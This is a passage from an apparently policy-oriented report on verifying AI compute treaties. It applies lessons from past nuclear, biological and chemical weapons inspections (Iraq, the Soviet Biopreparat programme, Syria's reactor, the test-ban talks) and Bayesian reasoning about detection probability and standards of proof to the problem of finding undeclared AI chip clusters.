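A proper grade would have helped most with Curveball. An analyst who followed the rules would probably have given him an F for reliability, since nobody had established who he was or what access he had. An "F3" in the estimate would have shown readers that his reliability was unknown, which the word "credible" hid. But the captains in Samet's study paid more attention to the number than to the letter, and the CIA analysts who already knew of the doubts about Curveball remained confident in him. Grading would not have helped with the tubes, the trucks or the tunnels, because the observations were accurate and the errors came afterwards.

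The inquiries into prewar intelligence on Iraq had more confidence in considering alternatives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed "group think" and found that the agencies had not used their existing remedies, such as devil's advocates and red teams (groups assigned to attack a conclusion). The closest thing to an outside check on the aluminum tubes assessment was a review by CIA contractors, who saw only the CIA's material and finished in one day. The WMD Commission thought that disciplined use of alternative hypotheses could have helped, but called special teams for alternative analysis "at best, an incomplete solution". It wanted analysts to test each piece of evidence against rival explanations as they worked, which is close to the method used in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

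A matrix with a row for the declared rocket would have made the tubes' exact match hard to overlook, but someone would have had to know about it, and the Army's rocket specialists did not. A matrix might also have made matters worse, because ACH's scoring favours hypotheses that involve deception. "Iraq is hiding a centrifuge programme" is consistent with Iraq's denials, the lack of other evidence and the tubes' resemblance to rockets, so it could easily have ranked first. The experiments on ACH found no gain in accuracy, so there is little reason to expect that analysts would have avoided this.

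The yellow rain case shows a different limit of scoring evidence against a matrix of hypotheses. In 1981 an intelligence team could have filled in its matrix perfectly and still missed the explanation, bee droppings, because nobody had listed it. Specialists in pollen and insects identified it after samples had reached laboratories outside the American government. An inspectorate would therefore gain more from showing its images to someone who builds cryptocurrency mines than from having its own staff score the evidence again.

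The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq failure, argued that better methods would have made analysts less certain, but that they would probably still have thought Iraq had weapons, because that was the most plausible reading of its behaviour. The commission partly agrees. It calls the starting hypothesis reasonable and doubts that closer study of Iraqi politics would have changed the result. Less certainty would still have been useful, because a government told that Iraq "probably" had biological weapons, based on one man whom American intelligence had never been allowed to question, would at least have known what to check before it acted.

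### Why these cases give no error rate

The assessments of Iraq, Kumchang-ri and yellow rain are famous because they were wrong, so they don't show how often such assessments are wrong. Three false alarms in 6 assessments would be a far worse record than three in 600. The 2002 estimate on Iraq also correctly judged that the country was developing missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed, but few people remember it for that. Intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, which made them readier to believe the worst in 2002.

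Some false alarms also go undiscovered. The Iraq errors were discovered because an army occupied the country, and the Kumchang-ri error because North Korea let inspectors in. A wrong accusation can stand for decades if nobody inspects the site. A verification body that kept a record of its judgements would also have to visit some of the sites it had cleared to measure its error rate.

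## What it means to find nothing

Finding nothing in a search justifies concluding that a country has no hidden cluster only if the search would probably have found one. Inspectors who clear a country usually leave out this premise.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the country has an undeclared cluster. Let d be the probability that the search finds the cluster if it exists. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after it comes up empty is

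p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 10 of 100 countries each hide a cluster, p is 10%. A search with a d of 80% finds 8 of the 10 clusters. The other 2 are among the 92 countries where inspectors found nothing, so each of those countries still has about a 2% chance of hiding one. A search with a d of 30% finds only 3 clusters and leaves 7 among 97 countries, so the chance for each is about 7%. "Inspectors found no undeclared cluster" would be true of these countries after either search, so it means little unless the inspectors also state d.

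The value of d depends on the target as well as the method. Satellites might reveal nearly every large data centre that nobody tries to hide but almost no small clusters inside working factories. A single value of d for "our satellite search" would therefore be misleading.

In the invented case, the chance of an undeclared cluster in the 30 MW building, given the evidence, was about 25%. Suppose the state now admits inspectors who would recognise such a cluster 95% of the time, and they see only mining machines. The probability that the building holds a cluster drops to 1.6%. But if the trade database is right, 12,000 H100-equivalents entered the country and are still unaccounted for, so the visit makes every other possible location more likely.

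### Repeating a search

When inspectors repeat a search, each empty result is not necessarily fresh evidence. Suppose that half of the places where a state might put a cluster are factories whose existing cooling equipment would hide it. A satellite search finds 60% of clusters in the other places and none in the factories, so its overall d is 30%.

An analyst who treats the searches as independent multiplies the 70% chance of a miss by itself each time. In fact, the chance of a miss can never fall below 50%, because no number of satellite images will reveal a cluster in a factory. With a p of 10%, the results are:

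| Empty searches | Probability if the searches were independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

After ten searches, the analyst underestimates the probability of a hidden cluster by a factor of about 17. If there is one, it is almost certainly in one of the factories, so visiting a few of them would be more useful than buying more images.

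### Iraq before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The declared areas were two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Other buildings at Tuwaitha housed secret research on two ways of enriching uranium, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

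The inspectors seem to have been right about the material they checked, because they found it again after the war. But their visits had almost no chance of detecting enrichment in buildings they did not enter. Even 20 visits that found nothing would have barely changed the probability of a secret programme.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything relevant to nuclear weapons and authorised the IAEA to inspect any suspected site. In April 1991 Iraq submitted a list that included 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. The list left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, according to an IAEA text on the Federation of American Scientists website.

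The first team of 35 arrived in May and found no positive evidence of a secret programme. Bombing had wrecked the buildings, and someone had stripped them of equipment and scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. An early aim was to find a suspected centrifuge programme, but Iraq had put much of its effort into an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. The team did notice that Tarmiya had a huge electrical supply, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the site was a transformer factory.

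American veterans of the electromagnetic method then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance images also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. The discs were magnets for the enrichment machines. A second team arrived unannounced at a military camp, where two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the enrichment equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods, and its declarations revealed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

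The May visit is a warning about d. Thirty-five people with sweeping powers visited the right places and found almost nothing, partly because they expected a different technology. Their best clue was a power supply too large for its declared use, and AI inspectors could look for the same mismatch.

### Why the gap existed

The IAEA's standard agreements did not equip it to find secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations for this gap. Negotiators around 1970 assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone. They also thought that states would refuse to give inspectors unrestricted access. Baker notes that these explanations usually come with little evidence, but Iraq showed that the assumption about intelligence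 agencies was false.

The IAEA then made two reforms. It started to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, and it drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states began to adopt in the late 1990s. Under the protocol, a state declares more of its nuclear-related activity, and inspectors can visit a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take samples anywhere in the country, with some exceptions. Many states have still not adopted the protocol.

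The reforms covered known sites as well as unknown ones. A speaker in *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a training video from the American national laboratory PNNL, argues that no reform made sense without checks for undeclared activity at declared sites. The drafters of an AI agreement should take that argument seriously, because a declared data centre already has the power, cooling and guards that a hidden hall of chips would need.

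### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. The convention has no inspectorate, so other governments depended on their intelligence services. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson relies largely on insiders' accounts and estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that Moscow set up in 1973, ran most of the facilities, many of which also made medicines or veterinary products as cover.

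American analysts long suspected, without proof, that Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea was a biological test site. German intelligence files from after the Second World War had pointed to the island, and by 1957 the analysts had photographs of it. A 1965 report still did not classify it as one, partly because its test grids were small and unlike those at American proving grounds. In fact, the Soviet military tested anthrax, plague and smallpox on animals there.

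In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but by March 1980 American intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a doctor who had spoken to others treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit the official explanation. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) described a programme to engineer new agents and said civilian plants could start producing them within days or weeks. It acknowledged that the evidence did not firmly tie those agents to known tests.

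Many officials remained unconvinced. Douglas MacEachin, then the CIA's chief of arms control, later said that the estimates of the 1980s "went beyond the evidence too many times". British and American officials also tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Because their prior for biological weapons was too low, they were not worried by evidence that should have worried them.

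This changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied far more detail about production and plans for use. British and American experts who visited Soviet sites from 1991 also saw aerosol test chambers and specialised milling equipment, although staff had cleaned up and memorised cover stories. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in January 1992 that the country had broken the convention.

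The defectors were better evidence for the programme's existence than for its quantities. The CIA and the Pentagon thought Alibek exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made, although visits to the plants revealed enormous capacity. Smithson, drawing heavily on Alibek, writes that a 1988 decision assigned smallpox and plague to the SS-18 missile. But according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for delivering them that way.

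Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on the programme meagre and often dubious in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s. They add that an unknown number of reports are still classified, so the agencies may have known more than the public record suggests. The agencies clearly missed the programme's scale, and satellite photography would not have revealed it, because the factories looked like ordinary industrial buildings from outside.

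### Supercomputers missing from the ranking

The closest case in computing involves machines that nobody had to declare. The voluntary Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a standard set of equations. In mid-2022 it listed one exascale machine (one that can do a billion billion operations per second), Frontier in the United States. Specialists believed that China already had two.

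The Next Platform, a trade publication, had reported both Chinese machines, one from the Sunway family of supercomputers and one from the Tianhe family, in October 2021, citing an unnamed source. The next month, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on the new Sunway machine. The team's paper described a run on about 42 million processor cores. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the Top500, has since said that specialists know roughly what the machines can do from such research papers. For the Sunway machine, the prize paper is better evidence than the news report because the team had used the machine.

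Pilz and colleagues note that Chinese announcements of supercomputers had often led to American sanctions on the companies and computing centres involved. In 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting any systems to the Top500, presumably to avoid more scrutiny. From then on, the list had a d of about zero for new Chinese machines. A missing entry was no evidence about whether a particular machine existed, because Chinese owners submitted nothing whether they had built one or not.

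Searching research papers worked well for Sunway because scientists who worked on the machine wanted credit and published their work. The staff of a secret AI cluster would have orders not to publish, so the same kind of search could find nothing. The Sunway case therefore doesn't show that hidden computers are usually discovered.

### Beijing Military City

The opposite error is to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. Joseph Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* comes close to this. Webster is a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and edits the *China-Russia Report*, where the article probably first appeared. The article mentions his appearance on the War on the Rocks podcast *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025), so it dates from about August 2025 or later.

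Beijing Military City is a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres under construction in south-west Beijing. Webster suggests it could hide a data centre campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He points to its size, signs of underground building, and a nearby lake that could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. The site's military purpose would explain why it is guarded.

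Webster acknowledges that the case is weak. He writes that a preliminary, non-specialist check found "no public evidence" of large AI facilities there. He adds that China's leaders would of course try to hide the evidence if they were committed to a covert programme.

That is true, but it can only lower d. In the formula, the probability after an empty search is never higher than p, whatever the value of d. If concealment were perfect, d would be zero and the probability would not change, so a reader who started at 1% should still be at 1%. A reader who becomes more suspicious because nobody has found anything is making a mistake similar to one some analysts made about Iraq in 2002.

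Webster's other points do little to raise the probability that the complex holds AI chips. Guards, tunnels and a large site are about as likely at a command centre without AI chips as at one with them, and Webster thinks the complex probably is a command centre. These features show that a data centre would fit there, but one would also fit in many other places in China.

The idea is at least testable. Webster has in mind hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, a million would need about 1,000 MW, which would require large power lines or a power station that analysts could look for. If they found none, the theory would require China to have hidden the power supply underground as well as the building, and the analyst should lower its probability. If a state could hide a supply that large only 20% of the time, the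 search for power lines has a d of 80%, and a probability of 1% falls to about 0.2%.

Missing evidence can point to concealment, but only when an innocent site would have left the evidence in place. At Tuwaitha, inspectors found burned records and buildings that someone had wrecked further after the bombing. Both findings were more likely if Iraq had something to hide.

### Whistleblowers and inspections

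A verification body can make an empty search more informative by raising d, the chance that it would detect a hidden cluster if one existed. It has to identify a suspicious site and then confirm what is there, so d is the product of the chances of doing each. If it has a 40% chance of identifying a hidden cluster and a 90% chance of confirming it on a visit, d is 36%. Perfect visits would raise d only to 40%, so this body should spend any additional money on finding sites.

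Insiders can identify sites that satellites can't. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes secure, anonymous reporting channels, with rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It models the rewards on an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties collected, and that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These payouts are good evidence that people respond to rewards, but they can't be used to estimate d, because nobody knows how many frauds went unreported.

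Suppose a hidden data centre has 100 staff, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 10% a year. If rewards and protection raised each person's chance to 5 in 1,000, the chance of at least one report would be 39%.

The Soviet programme suggests that a harsh enough state can keep the figure far lower. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior insider defected until 16 years after Biopreparat's founding. The secret police watched the staff constantly, and the programme divided knowledge into four levels of clearance, so many scientists only suspected what their work was for. A technician at an AI cluster might similarly not know that the government hadn't declared it.

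Inspections are better at confirming existing suspicions than at raising new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member state, with no right of refusal, but none has ever used this power. It may deter some cheating, but its d can't be estimated because there is no record of its use. An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by making short-notice visits routine, so that asking for one would not be an accusation.

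Even inspectors with very strong powers may not get quick results. In PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a former inspector calls the conditions in Iraq after 1991 "dream conditions for verification". The nuclear teams forced an admission about enrichment in less than two months. Smithson reports that the UN's biological inspectors, who also began work in 1991, did not get Iraq to admit producing biological agents until 1995. Enrichment had left behind magnets too heavy to blow up, while Iraq could pass off its main germ factory as a pesticide plant.

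### What a clean record is worth

Baker reviews how well verification has worked under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each category, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did much worse. For example, inspectors working under standard IAEA agreements missed secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria had built.

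The good record is less reassuring than it sounds because few states have tested these systems. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each of the strongest ones. If a system caught all of three attempts, its true d could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. Baker calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested because no state is known to have tried to build a secret plant to make weapons material while the protocol applied to it. It is encouraging, though, that inspectors used the protocol to find uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran.

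Some violations may also have gone undiscovered. Baker gives two reasons to think there were few. States that succeed in building nuclear weapons usually want others to know, for deterrence and prestige, and new governments often reveal their predecessors' secrets. The first reason applies less well to AI, because a state could use a hidden cluster for years, for example to break into foreign computer networks, and have nothing to gain by announcing it.

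With a government's consent, an AI inspectorate could estimate its detection probability, d, by having a few officials leave 20 real clusters off the list given to its analysts. If the analysts found 12 of them, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The test would probably overestimate d, because the owners of those clusters would not be trying as hard to hide them as a real cheater would.

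The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared facilities, but it has no comparable process for finding undeclared ones. It therefore does not certify that states without an Additional Protocol have no secret facilities. Among the 132 states that had one in force in 2021, it did not rule them out in 60. An AI verification body could be just as explicit about its limits by stating the smallest cluster its search would probably have found and drawing no conclusion about anything smaller.

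## How strong a finding must be before a body acts on it

In the invented case, the evidence implied about a 25% chance that the 30 MW building housed an undeclared AI cluster. The verification body would probably be wrong if it publicly accused the state on that basis, but doing nothing would mean accepting that risk of a serious breach. It needs a way to decide which responses that probability justifies.

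### Probability, confidence and standard of proof

Here, probability is how likely the building is to house a cluster. Analytic confidence is how well founded the estimate of that probability is. A standard of proof is how high the probability must be before a body takes a particular step. Analysts can estimate the probability and state their confidence in the estimate, but the standard of proof depends on what governments are willing to risk.

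Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows nothing about a building might also give 50% to each of two explanations, but one good photograph could change that estimate completely. The 25% in the invented case deserves low confidence, because reasonable changes to two of its inputs move it anywhere from 2% to 78%.

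American intelligence agencies have formal rules for expressing probability and confidence. The rules are in a directive known as ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from these terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
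| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a hidden cluster in the building is "unlikely", and a busy official might stop reading at that word. The term also covers everything from 20% to 45%, so a government can't tell from it whether the probability is above or below 30%. An inspectorate should therefore give the number as well.

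ICD 203 has no scale for confidence like the one it has for probability. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. They must not state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The inspectors could write that the building is unlikely (about 25%) to house an undeclared cluster, then say in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this estimate because they don't know where the imported chips went.

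Analysts have often failed to distinguish how probable a claim is from how confident they are in that judgement. In a 2007 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but gave no probability. A reader could take this to mean a 65% chance based on good sources or a 90% chance based on poor ones. In January 2025, ten years after ICD 203 took its present form, the CIA said "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely" than a natural one. This is coherent, because a probability can be above 50% even when the evidence is thin, but many readers will take "low confidence" to mean "probably not".

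Agencies also use different factors to decide how confident they are in a judgement. They all put source quality first, but only some consider how many assumptions the judgement needs or whether someone may be deceiving them. An inspectorate with staff from many countries would need to define its own confidence levels.

### When acting costs less than waiting

A standard of proof can be derived from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the building houses an undeclared cluster. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is acting when there is no cluster, and M the cost of a miss, which is failing to act when there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

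(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If 100 buildings each have a 10% chance of hiding a cluster, acting on all of them would cause 90 false alarms, and ignoring all of them would cause 10 misses. The two choices do equal harm, because 10 misses are as bad as 90 false alarms. If each building had a 25% chance, acting would cause 75 false alarms, while doing nothing would cause 25 misses, which are as bad as 225 false alarms.

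The formula holds only if acting always ends a real violation. If acting succeeds half the time, it prevents half the harm from a miss, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%.

The ratio of nine is a guess, because nobody can measure F and M: an insulted government and a secretly trained model are harms with no common unit. But a government that refuses to estimate the ratio still has to choose how much certainty it needs before approving an inspection, and that choice implies a ratio. If it requires 90% certainty, it is treating a needless inspection as nine times as bad as a missed cluster, which few governments would defend in public.

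The formula does not include confidence in the estimate. If the body has to decide today, an uncertain estimate of 25% justifies the same action as a firm one. If it can wait, low confidence is a reason to make simple checks first, because the results could easily move the estimate across the threshold for action. In 2011, Barack Obama's advisers estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid, partly because waiting for better evidence risked letting bin Laden escape.

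### A ladder of responses

Each response has its own bar, because a needless letter does far less harm than a needless sanction. The ratios below are illustrative:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Buy more satellite images and check trade records | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Put a confidential question to the state | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Inspect the building | 1 to 9 | 10% |
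| Tell member governments privately that there is probably a breach | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Publicly declare a breach | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Permanently cut off the state's supply of new chips | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A probability of 25% is high enough to justify more images, a question and an inspection, but well below the threshold for a public accusation. If the body accused states whenever the probability reached 25%, about three in four of the accusations at that level would be false, and governments would soon stop believing them. If inspectors visited the building and saw only mining machines, the probability would fall to 1.6%, below every threshold, and the body could close the file.

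The loss from a miss in the table is what the body loses by not taking that particular step while milder ones remain available. The body loses little by holding back an accusation if inspectors can enter the building next week. If the state refuses to let them in, the body loses more by holding back, so the threshold for an accusation should be lower. The refusal may also raise the probability that the state has undeclared compute.

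A ladder also makes it easier for governments to act together when they disagree about how far to trust the state. Four governments with different priors could put the probability of a breach at 6%, 25%, 42% and 62% on the same evidence. All four could support asking the state a question, and all but the most trusting could support an inspection. Only the most suspicious would want to tell the others that the state is probably in breach.

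A limit on inspections can raise the threshold for acting on a finding. If 60 buildings in one country were above 10%, the draft treaty's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year would force the body to choose the 20 most worth visiting, and it might never inspect a building at 12%.

### How the IAEA evaluates a state

The IAEA does not publish a percentage at which it acts, but it uses a similar order of steps. As the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains, a group of its staff continuously evaluates each state that has a safeguards agreement. The group uses three kinds of information:

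- **From the state:** declarations and accounting reports. The IAEA receives about 700,000 entries on nuclear material a year from all states together.
- **From the IAEA's own work:** inspections, measurements, camera footage and samples.
- **From elsewhere:** scientific papers, trade data, satellite images and information that other governments volunteer, including intelligence.

Intelligence from other governments is a very small part of the information the IAEA holds. Specialists assess whether it is technically accurate and whether its source is credible, then compare it with everything else on file. The IAEA acknowledges that some of it has turned out not to be credible. When such information raises doubts about a declaration, the IAEA always approaches the state concerned first, and this usually resolves the matter. It may then ask for clarification in writing or visit a site.

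The group's report goes through several internal reviews, including one by a committee of the safeguards department. These reviews can catch a team's mistakes, but outsiders can't easily judge how well they work. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Hibbs, Kuchinov and other American and Russian experts point out that the IAEA's public documents do not explain in detail how the groups avoid bias. They also want to know how the IAEA measures its performance in looking for undeclared activities. For declared sites, the agency sets target detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

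The IAEA's most favourable result is the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the IAEA must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The state also needs an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's report for 1999, published in 2000, contained the first broader conclusions, for two states. For 2025, the IAEA reached the conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with the necessary agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The number was also 75 in 2024.

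A state can lack the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. The European Union notes that Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The IAEA found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern.

The IAEA can also report that it cannot reach a conclusion. In January 2026 it warned Iran that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (warning reproduced in IAEA 2026). An AI inspectorate could report a similar finding if a state refused to open a building. It could be certain that it had been unable to verify the declaration even if the probability of hidden chips was only 25%, and governments could act on that finding without making an accusation that may be false.

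### The reactor in Syria

The IAEA went further in the case of a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, which Israel bombed in September 2007. Other governments alleged that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and not yet operating. Syria said it was a military building unconnected with nuclear work. By the end of October, Syria had cleared and levelled the site.

Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria then stopped cooperating. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes the evidence they had. Two governments supplied images of the wreckage that showed features a reactor would need, such as a containment structure and a pond for spent fuel. The IAEA bought a radar image, which was consistent with those images, and used commercial satellite images to confirm that the building was the right size.

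The pumps were especially good evidence because inspectors could check Syria's explanation for them. Syria said that the pumps sent river water to a treatment plant about 5 km away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing. Before the bombing, a pipe led from the destroyed building back to the river, and the pumps had enough capacity to cool a reactor of the alleged size. This arrangement would be likely at a reactor and very odd at a missile building.

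The samples were less conclusive. They contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israel's missiles. The IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution. It also found particles of graphite, a material such a reactor uses, but these were too small to test for purity.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building in Syria was "very likely" a reactor that the country should have declared. It added that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so inspectors must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. It gave no assessment of three other sites that governments had linked to the reactor, because it knew too little about them. The following month, its Board of Governors voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to declare Syria in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

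After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024, its successor let the inspectors back in. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. Newly uncovered cooling equipment at Dair Alzour was also consistent with a reactor. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that Syria had failed to report a plant for making the fuel and a site for storing it.

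The 2011 judgement has held up well, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the IAEA is right when it calls something "very likely". On the American scale the phrase would mean 80–95%, so between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 such judgements should be wrong.

Syria left the fuel undeclared for another 15 years after the Board's decision, but the decision kept the matter open until a government willing to answer took power. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the Board ended the finding of non-compliance without objection on 9 September 2026.

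### Reasonable grounds

Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) report that something happened if they find "reasonable grounds to believe" it. In April 2020 they applied this standard to three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third.

The "reasonable grounds" standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The investigators could not visit Ltamenah, so a criminal standard would have given Syria a strong incentive to keep them out. But "reasonable grounds" has no percentage attached, so one government may take it to mean 50% and another 80%, just as the army captains in Samet's study interpreted "possibly true" differently.

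In April 2021, after Syria had failed to take the steps the OPCW demanded, the organization's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. They could restore the rights later, which limited the harm a mistake could do. An AI agreement could likewise require weaker evidence to pause chip deliveries until an inspection than to end them permanently.

### Evidence from interested governments

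Inspectorates that use intelligence from governments face the objection that doing so makes them biased. Only a few countries have spy satellites and large networks of agents, and they are more likely to pass on evidence about rivals than about allies. The overall picture could therefore be unfair even if every report were true. Hibbs and colleagues note that some states feared in 2012 that the IAEA's use of such information, along with factors specific to each state, could lead to politically motivated conclusions.

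The UN inspectorate in Iraq showed that it was reasonable to fear inspections being used for spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspectorate's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The Security Council replaced the inspectorate with a new one that December.

But inspectors who refused all outside intelligence would lose some of their best leads, and hidden sites are hard to find even with those leads. A better remedy is to use intelligence to decide where to look and then collect separate evidence, as the IAEA did with Syria's pumps. This doesn't correct the bias in which countries come under suspicion. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites in every country would reduce that bias, because inspectors would be as likely to visit an ally of the United States as a rival.

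Iran's delegation to the IAEA objected more broadly to the Syrian case in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026). It argued that the IAEA should not base conclusions solely on outside information, satellite images or uncorroborated inferences, and that "non-conclusive assessments" should not lead to political action. Iran has an obvious interest in this argument, since the IAEA used much intelligence from other governments in its 2011 report on Iran. Iran is still right that such evidence is not enough on its own, but in Syria the IAEA also had its own samples and its inspectors' observations of the pumps. Requiring a conclusive assessment before any political action asks for too much, because a state that can demolish a building and bar inspectors can keep almost any assessment from being conclusive.

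A separate objection is that an accused state can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. In 2008 the IAEA asked Iran to explain documents about alleged weapons work, but the governments that had supplied some of them would not let the agency give Iran copies. A state in that position can't show that a date is impossible or a signature is forged.

Inspectors can partly get round this by asking about the facts instead of the document. For example, they can ask what a building's electricity is for without revealing who reported a hidden cluster. They can also recalculate the probability without the secret evidence. In the invented case, leaving out the unnamed official's claim would lower the probability from 25% to about 19%, which still justifies an inspection. Leaving out the import record instead would lower it to 8%, so if that record were secret, the inspection would depend on evidence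 that the state couldn't challenge.

A sensible rule would let secret evidence justify a question or an inspection, since the suspected state can then respond by letting inspectors in. For a public accusation, the evidence that the state has seen should be enough to meet the standard of proof without the secret evidence. Some real violators would escape public blame under this rule, but governments that want to accuse them could release more of what they know.

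### Three inspections or seven

Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept even if their estimates were perfect. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments far from a test site could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Western governments therefore wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious events on Soviet territory.

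In 1960 the Americans asked for 20 inspections a year. They later reduced their demand, partly because new research had found fewer Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. By early 1963 they wanted seven, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

If 5 of 100 suspicious events in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would give them a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would give them a 31% chance. Inspectors with good instruments would choose better than at random, so the real chances could have been higher, but seismology could not determine which of these chances was high enough.

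The answer depended on what each government feared. Soviet leaders saw inspections as an opening for spies. President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. Nikita Khrushchev believed American negotiators had told him three would be enough, and he resented being asked for more.

The governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection did not require inspections, and left underground testing legal. Over the following decades, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand underground tests. A total ban with three inspections might have missed a few secret tests, but the governments had compared it with a ban they could verify better rather than with no ban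 on underground tests.
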